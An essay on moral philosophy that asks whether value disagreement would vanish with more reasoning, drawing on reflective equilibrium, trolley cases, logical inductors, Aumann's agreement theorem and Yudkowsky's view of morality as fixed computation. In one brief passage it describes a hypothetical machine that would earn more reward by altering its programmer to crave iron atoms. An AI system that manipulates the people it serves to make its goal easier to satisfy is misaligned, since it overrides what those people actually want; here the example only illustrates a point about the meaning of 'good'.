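# Is disagreement about values a shortfall of computation or genuine underdetermination?

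## Two explanations of why people disagree about values

People disagree about capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and eating meat. Whole societies have disagreed about infanticide and polygamy. Philosophers study moral questions professionally and still disagree about what makes an action right and what justice requires. Hardly anyone doubts that moral disagreement is widespread. The dispute is over whether it would go away if people thought for long enough and well enough.

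In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), Jane thinks that eating meat is wrong and Eric thinks that it is not. Even if both know the same facts about farming and animal minds, there are two quite different explanations for their disagreement.

In the first explanation, at least one of them has stopped thinking too early. Perhaps Eric accepts that it is wrong to cause pain for a trivial benefit but has never asked what that implies about the food he eats. Perhaps Jane's principle would also forbid ploughing a field with mice in it, and she would loosen the principle if she noticed. Either way, the answer follows from what they already accept, and they could reach it by reasoning further.

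In the second explanation, Jane and Eric have both thought their values through. Jane gives animal suffering great weight and Eric gives it little. Each has reconciled that weighting with everything else they believe, and no rule of good reasoning favours one weighting over the other. Further thought would help them explain their views better, but they would still disagree.

On the shortfall view, which generalises the first story, value disagreement persists because people stop reasoning too early, and enough good reasoning would settle it. On the underdetermination view, which generalises the second, some value questions have no single answer because people's starting points and the rules of good reasoning don't together determine one. Both views can be true of different questions. Someone might think that enough good reasoning could settle the old dispute over slavery, but that the dispute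 over how much liberty to trade for equality has no single answer.

*Bounded Morality* (2026) gives a computational version of the shortfall view. Its agents share the same values but have limited resources for moral reasoning, which they can spend on breadth (distinguishing more of the beings affected) or depth (tracing consequences further). Agents who divide their resources differently can reach different verdicts, even though they are all approximating the same ideal. So disagreement doesn't prove that people's values conflict. But shared values are a premise of this argument, and we are trying to find out whether Jane and Eric share theirs.

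Philosophers on the other side speak of "radical" disagreement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines as disagreement that would persist in the most favourable circumstances human inquirers could hope to achieve. The underdetermination view offers one reason it might persist, which is that people would have nothing left to discover by reasoning.

### Facts and words

Much apparent disagreement about values is really disagreement about facts. One person supports the death penalty because they believe it deters murder, and another opposes it because they believe it does not. Good enough evidence about deterrence would end that dispute without either person changing their values. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026), which describes a chatbot that argues the opposing side with its users, classifies disputes about whether one thing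 causes another as empirical and disputes about which moral commitments should take priority as foundational.

Disagreements can also come from how people use words. *TruthSplit* (2026), a program that sorts disagreements by type, has a category for people who interpret the same concept differently, with "rights" as its example. If one speaker means claims against interference and another means claims to be given something, they can quarrel over "healthcare is a right" while each accepts what the other has in mind. Polygamy may be a similar case. If the members of one society mean that it is acceptable under their conditions, and the members of another mean that it is unacceptable under theirs, they have not contradicted each other and may even share the principle behind both judgments.

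The simplest form of subjectivism takes this too far. It holds that "eating meat is wrong" just means "I disapprove of eating meat". Jane and Eric are then each truly reporting their own attitudes, and their beliefs do not conflict. G. E. Moore objected in 1912 that this makes a paradigm case of disagreement merely apparent.

The shortfall and underdetermination views concern the disagreement that remains once the parties share the facts and mean the same thing by their words. Reaching that point is harder than it sounds, because differences in empirical and normative assumptions tend to occur together in an argument. *TruthSplit* puts both kinds of difference into a single category.

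### Reflective equilibrium

Both views refer to good reasoning about values, so both need an account of it. The dominant account in moral and political philosophy is the method of reflective equilibrium. The idea goes back to Nelson Goodman, who asked in the 1950s what justifies our rules for reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. He thought any purely logical justification would fail. In his view, we instead adjust the rules to fit the inferences we accept, and give up inferences that break rules we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Mikhail (2011) points out in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* that Rawls invented the phrase as a technical term, and that later writers have often read other meanings into it.

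In Rawls's version, a person begins with considered judgments, which are moral judgments made while reasonably well informed, not scared or upset, and with nothing to gain or lose from the result. The person then looks for general principles that would account for those judgments. Where the principles and judgments conflict, the person revises one or the other until they fit.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) gives an example. You believe that we should maximise average well-being. The principle works well in the first few cases, where it implies that you should get vaccinated and give $100 to charity instead of buying lottery tickets. Then someone argues that eugenics could maximise well-being, and the conclusion strikes you as plainly false. Any of four responses is permissible: you can keep the principle and ignore the intuition, set the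 case aside for later, change the principle, or become more tolerant of cases that do not quite fit it.

Versions of reflective equilibrium differ in how much has to fit together. In a narrow equilibrium, a person matches principles to their initial judgments and corrects a few irregularities. In a wide equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Ideally they would consider every plausible principle and every argument, though Rawls doubted that anyone could do this. The term is also ambiguous. *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, notes that philosophers usually mean a temporary state of coherence, which the next argument may upset, while many of the forum's members mean the stable state reached after all possible moral arguments.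 The shortfall view is a claim about that stable state, but we can observe people only in the temporary one.

Reflective equilibrium could converge in two senses. Intrapersonal convergence means that one person reaches the same end point whichever permissible path their reflection takes. Interpersonal convergence means that people with different starting commitments reach the same end point. (Baumgaertner and Lassiter use "intrapersonal convergence" more loosely, for a person who reaches any equilibrium at all.) The method guarantees neither kind of convergence. Rawls acknowledged that even a single person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of reflection might affect which principles they settle on, but he set the matter aside.

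### Three cases

Philosophers and psychologists have tested moral reasoning on a small stock of invented cases, and three of them matter here.

The oldest example is the judge in Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who committed it, and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot compared this with the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer onto a track where one man is working or onto one where five are. In both cases, one death would save five people. Most of us think the driver should steer towards the one man, but most of us are appalled at framing the innocent man.

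Foot explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them, and held that the negative ones are generally stricter. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would be injuring one person in order to help others, which the stricter duty forbids.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) changed one detail to create the bystander case. The driver has fainted, and you are standing by a switch that would turn the trolley from the five onto the one. If you do nothing, you fail to save five people but kill nobody. By Foot's reasoning, you should therefore leave the switch alone, just as the judge should leave the innocent man alone. Yet Thomson thought you may throw the switch.

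In the footbridge case, you are standing above the track beside a very heavy man, and you can stop the trolley only by shoving him into its path. Everyone to whom Thomson put the case said that this would be impermissible. She argued that turning the trolley and shoving the man both redirect a threat from five people to one, but that shoving a man off a bridge in itself violates someone's rights, whereas turning a trolley onto a track does not.

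People can disagree about the verdict, which is the judgment on a case, or about the framework, which is the moral theory someone gives as the reason for it. Foot and Thomson agreed that the driver may turn but disagreed about why. Baumgaertner and Lassiter open their paper with two imaginary people who disagree about the verdict, Megan, who thinks it impermissible to push the man, and David, who does not.

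Thomson returned to the trolley problem over decades and eventually changed her mind. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* reports that she no longer thought she had been right to reject Foot's solution, and argues that her later position is mistaken. Her reversal is consistent with both explanations of disagreement. It could be that she finally saw something she had missed, or made an error, as the shortfall view would suggest, but it could also be that the problem has more than one stable answer and she moved between two of them, as the underdetermination view would have it.

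### Moral realism is a different question

Moral realism is the thesis that there are moral truths that don't depend on human practices or thinking. Anti-realists deny this. Some hold that there are no moral facts, others that moral truth varies with a society's standards, and others that a moral judgment is an attitude, like a desire, and so neither true nor false.

Realists and anti-realists can each hold either the shortfall view or the underdetermination view. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an informal essay by a writer with a doctorate in the subject, illustrates this with four characters. A naturalist realist, who thinks that moral facts are part of the natural world, and an anti-realist follower of Kant can agree that all humans would converge on the same ideals after the right kind of reflection. They disagree only about whether to call the result a truth. A non-naturalist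 realist and an anti-realist follower of Hume can agree that human values are too different to converge, though the realist still thinks one set of values is correct.

That last position is consistent, but few realists want it. Russ Shafer-Landau says that if moral truths exist and the best possible reflection cannot find them, realism is a coherent position with "about zero appeal". Most realists therefore hold that we can know at least some moral truths in favourable conditions. Many also allow that some questions have no correct answer, because the terms are vague or the values at stake have no common measure. They can accept underdetermination for those questions and reject it for the rest. This concession may not help them much. Don Loeb and others have objected that the questions that look vague are mostly not the ones competent people dispute most fiercely. If the fiercest disputes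 were merely vague, we would expect at least the experts to notice and become less confident.

So moral realism could be false even if everyone would converge on the same values, and true even if they would not. One can also investigate convergence without first settling whether there are moral truths. Rawls approached his own method this way, describing it as "a kind of psychology".

### Why agreement and disagreement are weak evidence

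Two people who reflect at length can end up agreeing for reasons other than having found the answer. J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are any moral facts, argued that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. Mackie used this to explain why moral codes differ, but it explains agreement just as well. Two monogamous societies will agree about monogamy, and however much they agree, this doesn't show that they reached their view by reasoning.

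People can also agree because of how they reason rather than because of the subject they are reasoning about. Baumgaertner and Lassiter observe that two people may reach the same equilibrium because they happened to resolve their conflicts in similar ways. If one had dropped a principle where the other dropped an intuition, they might have disagreed. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* makes the related point that there may be one series of arguments that would lead everyone to the same view and others, equally acceptable to the people who heard them, that would lead them to different views. General agreement would then be possible, but it would not single out one answer.

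Persistent disagreement doesn't prove that there is no answer either. Mackie conceded that the diversity of moral codes does not directly imply that there are no moral facts. The parties may be ignorant, biased or self-interested, or they may need more time. Derek Parfit suggested in 1984 that secular moral reasoning had a short history, and that it was too early to draw conclusions from the failure of ethicists to agree. I find this reply hard to dismiss, but people could keep giving it however long the disagreement lasted.

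This reply is hard to dismiss, but defenders of the shortfall view can always say that more time is needed, since nobody has ever completed a wide reflective equilibrium.

### Three tests

What would help is to vary one thing at a time and see whether the end point moves.

The test of interpersonal convergence is whether people who start from different views come to agree after reflection. If Jane and Eric begin far apart and reflection brings them together, that supports the shortfall view, provided the agreement isn't due to something else, such as social pressure. If they still disagree, we can follow T. M. Scanlon's advice, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, and retrace both reflections to see whether the split came from their initial judgments, later adjustments, or the principles each happened to consider. We then ask who chose better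 at each point where they diverged. Sometimes the answer may be neither, and then both views are equally justified.

If a person would reach different conclusions about values after hearing the same arguments in a different order, then reflection is path dependent, and the person's starting commitments do not determine where they will end up.

The same person, considering the same arguments, may reach different values under different rules of reflection. Rawls lets people discard judgments in which they have little confidence. Imagine someone with far-right commitments who also feels a faint pull towards equality. If they follow Rawls's rule, they discard that judgment at the start. If they keep it, they may later find principles that support it and end up with very different values. Both procedures have serious defenders. Unless there is some further reason to prefer one, the choice of procedure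 settles what the person's own values were supposed to settle.

Both views predict that people who have barely begun to reflect will differ by starting point, order and procedure, so a failed test does not by itself establish the underdetermination view. A defender of the shortfall view can also argue that order effects are ordinary mistakes, which a person who has read the psychology can correct for. More useful evidence would be whether the gaps shrink as reflection gets longer and better. An early result is discouraging for the shortfall view. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that order and framing swayed the judgments of professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

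## What logic and probability theory say about longer reasoning

Mathematicians write down their starting commitments as axioms and agree on what counts as a valid step from them. They can therefore prove which questions a reasoner who never stopped thinking would settle and which would stay open forever. Nobody reasons about values from a written list of axioms, so these proofs don't decide anything about Jane and Eric directly. But they give the shortfall and underdetermination views an exact form, which makes it easier to see what a defender of either would have to show about values.

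### A far digit of pi

You might not know whether a computer is about to print "yes" or "no". If the answer depends on a coin that someone tossed in another room, thinking won't help, and you have to look at the coin. If it depends on whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even, you can calculate it without any new information about the world, because the digit follows from the definition of pi, which you already accept. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Logical Induction* to introduce logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts.

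Standard probability theory has no place for uncertainty about the result of a calculation. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth, and every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". So anyone who obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. A sensible person who hasn't done the calculation would violate these laws by putting the chance of a 7 at about 10%.

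On the shortfall view, value disagreement is a case of logical uncertainty, and Eric's answer about meat is like a digit he hasn't calculated yet. To understand this view, we need an account of how people can reason well before they have worked out the answer.

### Sentences priced like shares

Garrabrant and colleagues represent a reasoner's beliefs as market prices. Each day, every sentence of some formal language has a price from $0 to $1. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Pₙ(φ) denotes the price of φ on day n.

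A slow process runs alongside the market, proving theorems from a fixed set of axioms, Γ. By day n it has a finite list of theorems, and the list only grows. In the standard example, the list for day n contains everything that can be proved in n characters or fewer from the usual axioms of arithmetic.

A trader is a program that takes in the whole history of prices and issues orders to buy and sell. Its running time on day n may grow only as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Its orders must also change smoothly as prices change. Without that rule, the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" would have no workable price. If the price were below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy; if the price were 50 cents or more, it would be false and they would sell.

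A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profit at bounded risk. Each day, the theorems proved so far rule out some assignments of true and false to sentences, and the trader's holdings have a value under each remaining assignment. Exploitation means that these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the statement is proved, the trader might lose everything it has paid. Once it is proved, every share is worth a dollar, so the possible loss stops growing and each new share adds a certain profit of 50 cents, without limit.

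A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends five dollars. At least one of the sentences must be true, so the shares are worth at least ten dollars, even though the trader will never find out which is true.

A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader with this limited computing time exploits it. If an efficient program could find a pattern in mathematics that the prices didn't reflect, a trader could use the pattern to get rich. For example, if the market priced "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for one far digit after another, a trader could sell those shares and be right nine times in ten. The prices of a logical inductor therefore go to about 10 cents for such digits while the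 calculation is out of reach, and each price later goes to a dollar or to nothing.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, whatever the axioms, a computer program can generate such a market. Their program pools a growing list of traders, each held to a budget. On day n it searches for prices at which the pool's trades for that day cannot gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. These daily limits of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never add up to more than a dollar, so the pool's total gain can't exceed a dollar either. The method is far too slow to use in practice, but the interesting results are about what happens when it runs forever.

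### What the prices settle on

The price of every sentence converges. That is, the limit

P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ) as n → ∞

exists for every φ. If the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high. It would make at least 20 cents every time round while never holding more than one share.

The limiting prices also fit together as probabilities should:

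- if Γ proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1;
- if Γ refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0;
- if Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

For questions that the axioms settle, these results fully support the shortfall view. Two logical inductors over the same axioms may start with very different prices, but in the limit they agree on every theorem and every refutable statement. Early mistakes don't change this, because a logical inductor whose prices are altered on finitely many days is still a logical inductor with the same limits. This holds even if every price is set to zero on day 23.

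Independent statements, which the axioms neither prove nor refute, behave differently. If φ is independent of Γ, then

0 < P∞(φ) < 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues sketch the proof with a trader who starts with one dollar. The trader spends 50 cents on shares of φ when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on more when it drops below 25 cents, and so on, always spending half of what is left. If the price sank towards zero, the trader would buy an unlimited number of shares for a dollar in total. Since φ is independent, no theorem will ever rule out that φ is true and each share is worth a dollar. The trader would then be exploiting the market, so the price cannot sink to zero. The same argument applied to "not φ" shows that it cannot rise to a dollar.

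How far from 0 and 1 the price must stay depends on how complicated the statement is. Let κ(φ) be, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. There is a positive constant C, the same for all sentences, such that for every independent φ

C × 2^(−κ(φ)) ≤ P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

Each additional bit of complexity halves the guaranteed margin, so the margin may be tiny for a very long statement.

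### Two good reasoners, two limits

These bounds are wide, and two inductors over the same axioms can end up at different points within them. For example, we can add a trader with no budget limit to the pool in the program described above. It buys φ whenever the price is below 90 cents and sells φ whenever the price is above 90 cents.

If the price settled at 80 cents, the new trader would keep buying every day, and its gains would grow without limit if φ were true. The other traders have budgets, so their losses could not cancel those gains. But the program chooses prices so that the pool as a whole cannot gain without limit. At 95 cents, the new trader would keep selling every day, and its gains would grow without limit if φ were false. Since φ is independent, neither possibility is ever ruled out, so the price has to settle at 90 cents. The new trader's own losses are bounded, so the other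 traders still cannot exploit the market, and the result is a logical inductor. The same construction with 10 cents in place of 90 cents gives another logical inductor.

So one inductor can end up giving an independent statement a probability of 90% and another 10%, even though they share all their axioms, have had unlimited time, and no efficient trader could ever profit from an error in either one. If we count both as permissible ways for a single person to reason, even intrapersonal convergence fails for that statement.

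It is less clear how far apart two inductors can drift over many questions at once. The forum post *universal inductors* asks whether the ratio between two inductors' limiting probabilities must have a fixed upper bound across all statements when both begin with no axioms. With such a bound, the two could still disagree about any given statement. The bound would matter little for this comparison, since 90% and 10% differ only by a factor of nine but are far enough apart to lead people to opposite decisions.

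### Provable, independent, or just hard

The best-known independent statement in mathematics is the continuum hypothesis. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of both. The continuum hypothesis is his conjecture that no infinite collection has a size in between. Cantor's theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory, so the probability that a logical inductor over those axioms gives it converges to 1. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that the axioms, if consistent, cannot refute the conjecture, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. The probability that a logical inductor gives the conjecture therefore converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and that value depends on the inductor.

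Independence is relative to a list of axioms. Gödel thought the continuum hypothesis was either true or false, and hoped mathematicians would find new axioms to decide it. Others think there are no mathematical facts beyond what the axioms determine. A proof of independence doesn't settle this disagreement. A moral realist can take Gödel's attitude to a value question that a person's commitments leave open.

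Before Cohen, nobody could have told from the lack of a proof alone that none existed. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If the axioms are strong enough to describe computer programs, no computable rule can give, for every sentence and every degree of closeness to 1, a day after which the price would be at least that close if the sentence were a theorem. With such a rule, a program could test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether the price had missed one of these deadlines. If the sentence were a theorem, the search would eventually succeed. Otherwise, the limiting price would be below 1, so the price would eventually miss a deadline. But with axioms this strong, no program can sort theorems from non-theorems for every sentence.

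This matters for Parfit's suggestion that moral philosophy needs more time. Even in mathematics, where everything is explicit, there is no general rule for how long to work on a question before giving up. A separate argument that the question is independent, like those Gödel and Cohen gave, can justify stopping. Establishing the underdetermination view for a particular value question requires a similar argument, and it is not enough to point out that people have argued about the question for 2,000 years.

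Mathematical results from 2026 show why that shortcut is risky. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, sometimes working with mathematicians, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe a single OpenAI release in October with results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, 63% of them full solutions. Some of the 3,600 or so remaining problems may need only more work and others may be independent of the usual axioms, but the failed attempts don't show which are which.

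However, I would not use these results to predict what will happen in ethics, because mathematicians already agreed on the axioms and could check each proof line by line. The successes show how much can remain undiscovered for lack of reasoning when the starting points are fixed, but the dispute about values is partly about whether they are fixed.

### A toy morality

A small example makes the parallel with values concrete. Consider only the things that people do to hens, and suppose that Eric begins with four commitments:

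1. Any act that causes pain for a trivial benefit is wrong.
2. Keeping hens in cramped cages causes them pain.
3. The only benefit of the cages is slightly cheaper eggs, and that is trivial.
4. Killing a well-kept hen painlessly for dinner causes no pain, and its benefit is trivial too.

Eric may never have put these commitments together. If he does, he will conclude in two steps that keeping hens in cramped cages is wrong. Commitments 2 and 3 imply that the cages cause pain for a trivial benefit, and by commitment 1, anything that does so is wrong. If Eric goes on buying the cheap eggs with a clear conscience, he has stopped thinking too early, and the shortfall view is right about him.

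His commitments don't settle whether it is wrong to kill a hen painlessly for dinner, and we can prove this. Imagine two complete moral codes, one strict and one lenient. Caging hens is wrong in both, but killing them painlessly is wrong only in the strict code. Both codes satisfy all four commitments, because commitment 1 applies only to acts that cause pain. If the premises of a valid proof are true in a code, its conclusion is true in that code too. So no proof from the four commitments could show that the killing is wrong, which is false in the lenient code, or that it is permissible, which is false in the strict one. Gödel and Cohen used the same basic strategy on a much larger scale, with versions of set theory in which the continuum hypothesis holds and versions in which it fails.

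Eric cannot work out from his four commitments whether the killing is wrong, however long he thinks. He could settle the question by adding a fifth. If he adopts the principle that it is wrong to end a life that is going well for a trivial benefit, the killing is wrong. If he instead adopts the principle that nothing we do to a hen is wrong unless it hurts her, the killing is permissible. Each principle is consistent with his four existing commitments.

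Logical inductors can take on a new axiom too. One replaces the price of each sentence φ with its price conditional on the new axiom ψ,

Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ),

capped at 1, since early prices may be inconsistent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting market is a logical inductor over the enlarged set of axioms. This works for any ψ that is consistent with the rest, however improbable it was beforehand. *what are universal inductors again*, another forum post, explains that an inductor which starts from no axioms at all can serve for arithmetic, for set theory or for any other theory one likes, provided that someone conditions it on that theory's theorems. The same method of reasoning is available to the Eric who adopts the strict principle and the Eric who adopts the lenient one, and it gives neither of them a reason to switch. In this sense adding the axiom is a choice.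 No computation from the original four commitments could have produced it.

A defender of the shortfall view can rightly reply that nobody has only four moral commitments. Perhaps Eric is also certain that it would be wrong to kill a contented dog painlessly for a trivial benefit, and that whatever protects dogs protects hens. Then his wider commitments do settle the question, and it seemed open only because we left some of them off the list. The real dispute is therefore whether people's commitments are rich enough to settle the questions they fight about. The shortfall view requires that they are, and the example gives no reason to think that they are or aren't. Some writers go further and claim that morality is itself a fixed computation, which would leave nothing to choose. Wei Dai disputes this claim.

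Eric might also try to pick the fifth principle by a rule, such as preferring the simpler one, but his original four principles don't contain a preference for simplicity in morals. If he already held that preference, it should have been on the list; otherwise, he has to choose whether to adopt it.

All the results above assume that the axioms are consistent and that the reasoner never takes one back, but moral commitments can conflict and be revised. Suppose that Eric also believes there is nothing wrong with how his uncle runs an egg farm, and the uncle uses cramped cages. Eric's commitments now contradict one another. He could condemn his uncle, weaken the principle about pain, doubt that the hens really suffer, or decide that cheap eggs are not so trivial after all. Any of these would restore consistency, but they lead to different moral views. Baumgaertner and Lassiter describe a similar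 range of permissible responses to a conflict. So reasoning for longer can also open a question, as when thinking about his uncle gives Eric a reason to doubt the premises of his proof that the cages are wrong.

### When two people compare opinions

Eric has been thinking alone and might do better by talking to Jane. A well-known theorem seems to imply that they would then agree.

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann considered two people who have the same prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities before either receives private information. Each then learns different things and updates correctly. Aumann proved that if their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the two probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

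To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Jane puts the probability that caged hens are in chronic pain at 70% and that Eric puts it at 40%. Consider all the situations compatible with this common knowledge. In every one of them, Jane's private information, whatever it is, leads her to 70%, so the average probability of chronic pain over all of them must be 70%. Eric's information leads him to 40% in every one of them, so the average must also be 40%. But Jane and Eric share a prior, which gives only one average over the same set of situations, so their differing estimates cannot be common knowledge.

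Aumann's people are perfect Bayesian reasoners, so they already know every digit of pi. This seriously limits what his model can show about whether people disagree because they haven't thought enough. In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), Robin Hanson considered people who would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but make errors because they lack the computing power. He assumed they agree that their estimates satisfy certain easily checked consistency conditions. He showed that such people can agree to disagree about a quantity only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. This error is averaged over all possible situations, so it doesn't depend on which situation is the actual one, and private information about the world therefore can't be what sustains the disagreement.

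This result supports the shortfall view. If Jane and Eric met Hanson's conditions and still disagreed after hearing each other out, at least one of them would have miscalculated.

Aumann also left open how long it takes to reach common knowledge. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that the conversation can be short. Two people with a common prior can, with high probability, bring their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 to within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. For a gap of 0.1, that is about a hundred bits, up to a constant factor, however much each of them knows. Aaronson also gave a procedure by which people with limited computing power can imitate such a conversation, but it takes time exponential in 1/ε⁶. When ε is 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is already a million, so the procedure is too slow to use in practice.

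Averaging their views would not be an adequate substitute for Jane and Eric's conversation. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, a forum post on the same kind of market, considers two inductors over the axioms of arithmetic, one with far more computing time than the other. On a series of hard sentences, the slower one can do no better than 50%, while the faster one has worked out the answers and is close to 0 or 1. The average of the two is always close to one quarter or three quarters. A trader can buy at three quarters, sell at one quarter and be right every time, so the average is exploitable although neither inductor is. When one party has simply got further with a calculation, a compromise loses part of what that party has found out.

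### Do people share a prior about values?

All three results about agreement assume a common prior. This assumption is controversial even for factual questions. Aumann supported it with John Harsanyi's argument that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. The assumption is much harder to defend for values.

Aumann's theorem covers the probabilities Jane and Eric assign to claims about the hens, but not how much they care about the hens. They could agree exactly on how likely caged hens are to suffer, and how badly, and still disagree about whether to ban the cages.

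One could try to apply the theorem to values by treating "it is wrong to kill a hen painlessly for dinner" as a claim with a probability, but this requires two more assumptions. The first is that Jane and Eric are estimating the same thing. A moral realist would accept this, but if each is trying to estimate their own extrapolated values, there is no reason their answers should match. The second is that they share a common prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities to moral claims before any evidence comes in. People with different starting commitments don't, so assuming a common prior rules out from the start the disagreement that the theorem was supposed to resolve.

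One argument for common priors seems to apply to values as well. Suppose Eric discovers that he is an optimist about the economy only because his parents were. He has no reason to think that his parents' temperament is correlated with economic growth, so he ought to lose some confidence. Suppose he also discovers that he gives little weight to hens only because he grew up on a farm, and that he would have agreed with Jane had he grown up in her family. Should he lose confidence in the same way?

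If there is a moral fact that both upbringings were supposed to track, then yes, and he has a reason to move towards Jane. If there isn't, the discovery has much less force. A father can know that he would have loved a different child if the hospital had sent him home with a different baby, without concluding that he is mistaken about which child to love. People disagree about whether Eric's weighting is more like a forecast or a father's love, and none of the three theorems bears on that question.

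The results apply well to disagreements about values when people share their starting commitments. If Jane accepts Eric's four commitments about hens and still thinks the cages are fine, one of them has made an error, and an honest conversation ought to expose it. But on painless killing, each could know exactly what the other thinks and why, find no mistake on either side, and still disagree.

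## Whether a person's values are a fixed computation

Eric can list his four commitments about hens, but he couldn't write down all his real values. The shortfall view can still be right about him if those values define a specific question that he hasn't finished answering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2008 that moral thinking works this way. Wei Dai replied in 2012 that moral thinking may not lead to an answer.

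### Two calculators

Suppose you press 2, + and 3 on each of two calculators. One computes what 2 + 3 is, so if it displays 6 it has made a mistake. The other computes what it will display when someone presses those keys, so whatever it displays is correct, whether that is 6 or 40.

In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people who ask what is right are like the calculator that adds. Eric's question is closer to "What will keep my friends from getting hurt, and how can we all have more fun?", followed by about a thousand more items, and he can get the answer wrong. If he were asking "What will I decide to do?", any decision would be correct.

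Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a machine whose goal is to give its programmer whatever the programmer wants, and which scores more for satisfying strong wants than weak ones. The machine would score 20 for supplying something scarce that the programmer weakly wants, but 60 for altering the programmer to crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying that. Hardly anyone would agree to be altered in this way, which suggests that by "good" we don't mean "whatever people end up wanting".

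The adding calculator in this analogy can't inspect its own circuits or print out the question it is working on, which is too complicated for a short summary. Yudkowsky thinks we are in the same position. Moral arguments can change what we value, and even what we count as a moral argument, but he holds that all these changes come from one starting point. One starting point can lead to several end points, so this claim is weaker than it sounds.

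### Being wrong about one's own values

The most exact statement of the theory is Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on a reference site about mathematics and AI. On this theory, "right" names a logical constant for each person at a given moment, which has a definite value whether or not anyone has calculated it. The constant is the result of extrapolating that person's way of making decisions by adding knowledge, arguments and self-understanding. Nobody can carry out the whole extrapolation, so everybody is unsure what is right. This moral uncertainty is a kind of logical uncertainty, like uncertainty about a far digit of pi.

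Arbital compares the constant to the number of apples on a table. Six apples have no "6" tag attached, but there are six of them even if nobody looks, and a person can miscount them. A pill that made you see seven would not add an apple. Similarly, a pill that made you think murder was fine would not make murder fine, but would only make you act on the answer to a different question.

Arguments also change what people think is right, so the theory needs a way to tell arguments from pills. Arbital's answer is to include in the extrapolation the person's own standards for distinguishing valid arguments from things that merely change their mind, such as a flashing pattern that hijacks the brain. The result then depends heavily on those standards, so if Eric's are vague about which kinds of persuasion are legitimate, the constant may be vague too.

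A person can be wrong about what their own values imply. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky compares a person's morality to the short description of a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer. One such machine has six states and two symbols, yet it prints about 4.6 × 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops. Someone could memorise the description without knowing how many ones the machine will print.

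Yudkowsky's example is Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong. Bob might be mistaken about what a fetus can perceive. His definition of "person" might rest on a confusion about consciousness, and he might change it once the confusion cleared. His Christian upbringing might still sway him although he no longer accepts it as a reason, or he might believe that God settles moral questions when there is no God. If Bob has made any of these errors, more knowledge or thought could change his verdict without giving him new values from outside. The shortfall view describes cases like these best.

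But being divided over a moral question doesn't always mean being uncertain about an answer one could find. Yudkowsky, in *Moral uncertainty*, imagines an agent whose true values depend on a fair coin that someone tossed inside a sealed box and then blew up. If the agent can never learn how the coin landed, it will act exactly as if it had one fixed set of values that gives each possibility half the weight. For Yudkowsky, moral uncertainty requires that some conceivable observation could resolve it. A similar point applies to thinking. If Eric could never work out, however long he thought, whether killing a hen painlessly is wrong, then his being 50% sure is more like a permanent compromise than a guess at a digit of pi.

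### Two people, two questions

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected to this theory much as Moore had objected to simple subjectivism. If Bob means only that his own morality prohibits abortion, Sally can accept what he says and still think abortion isn't wrong.

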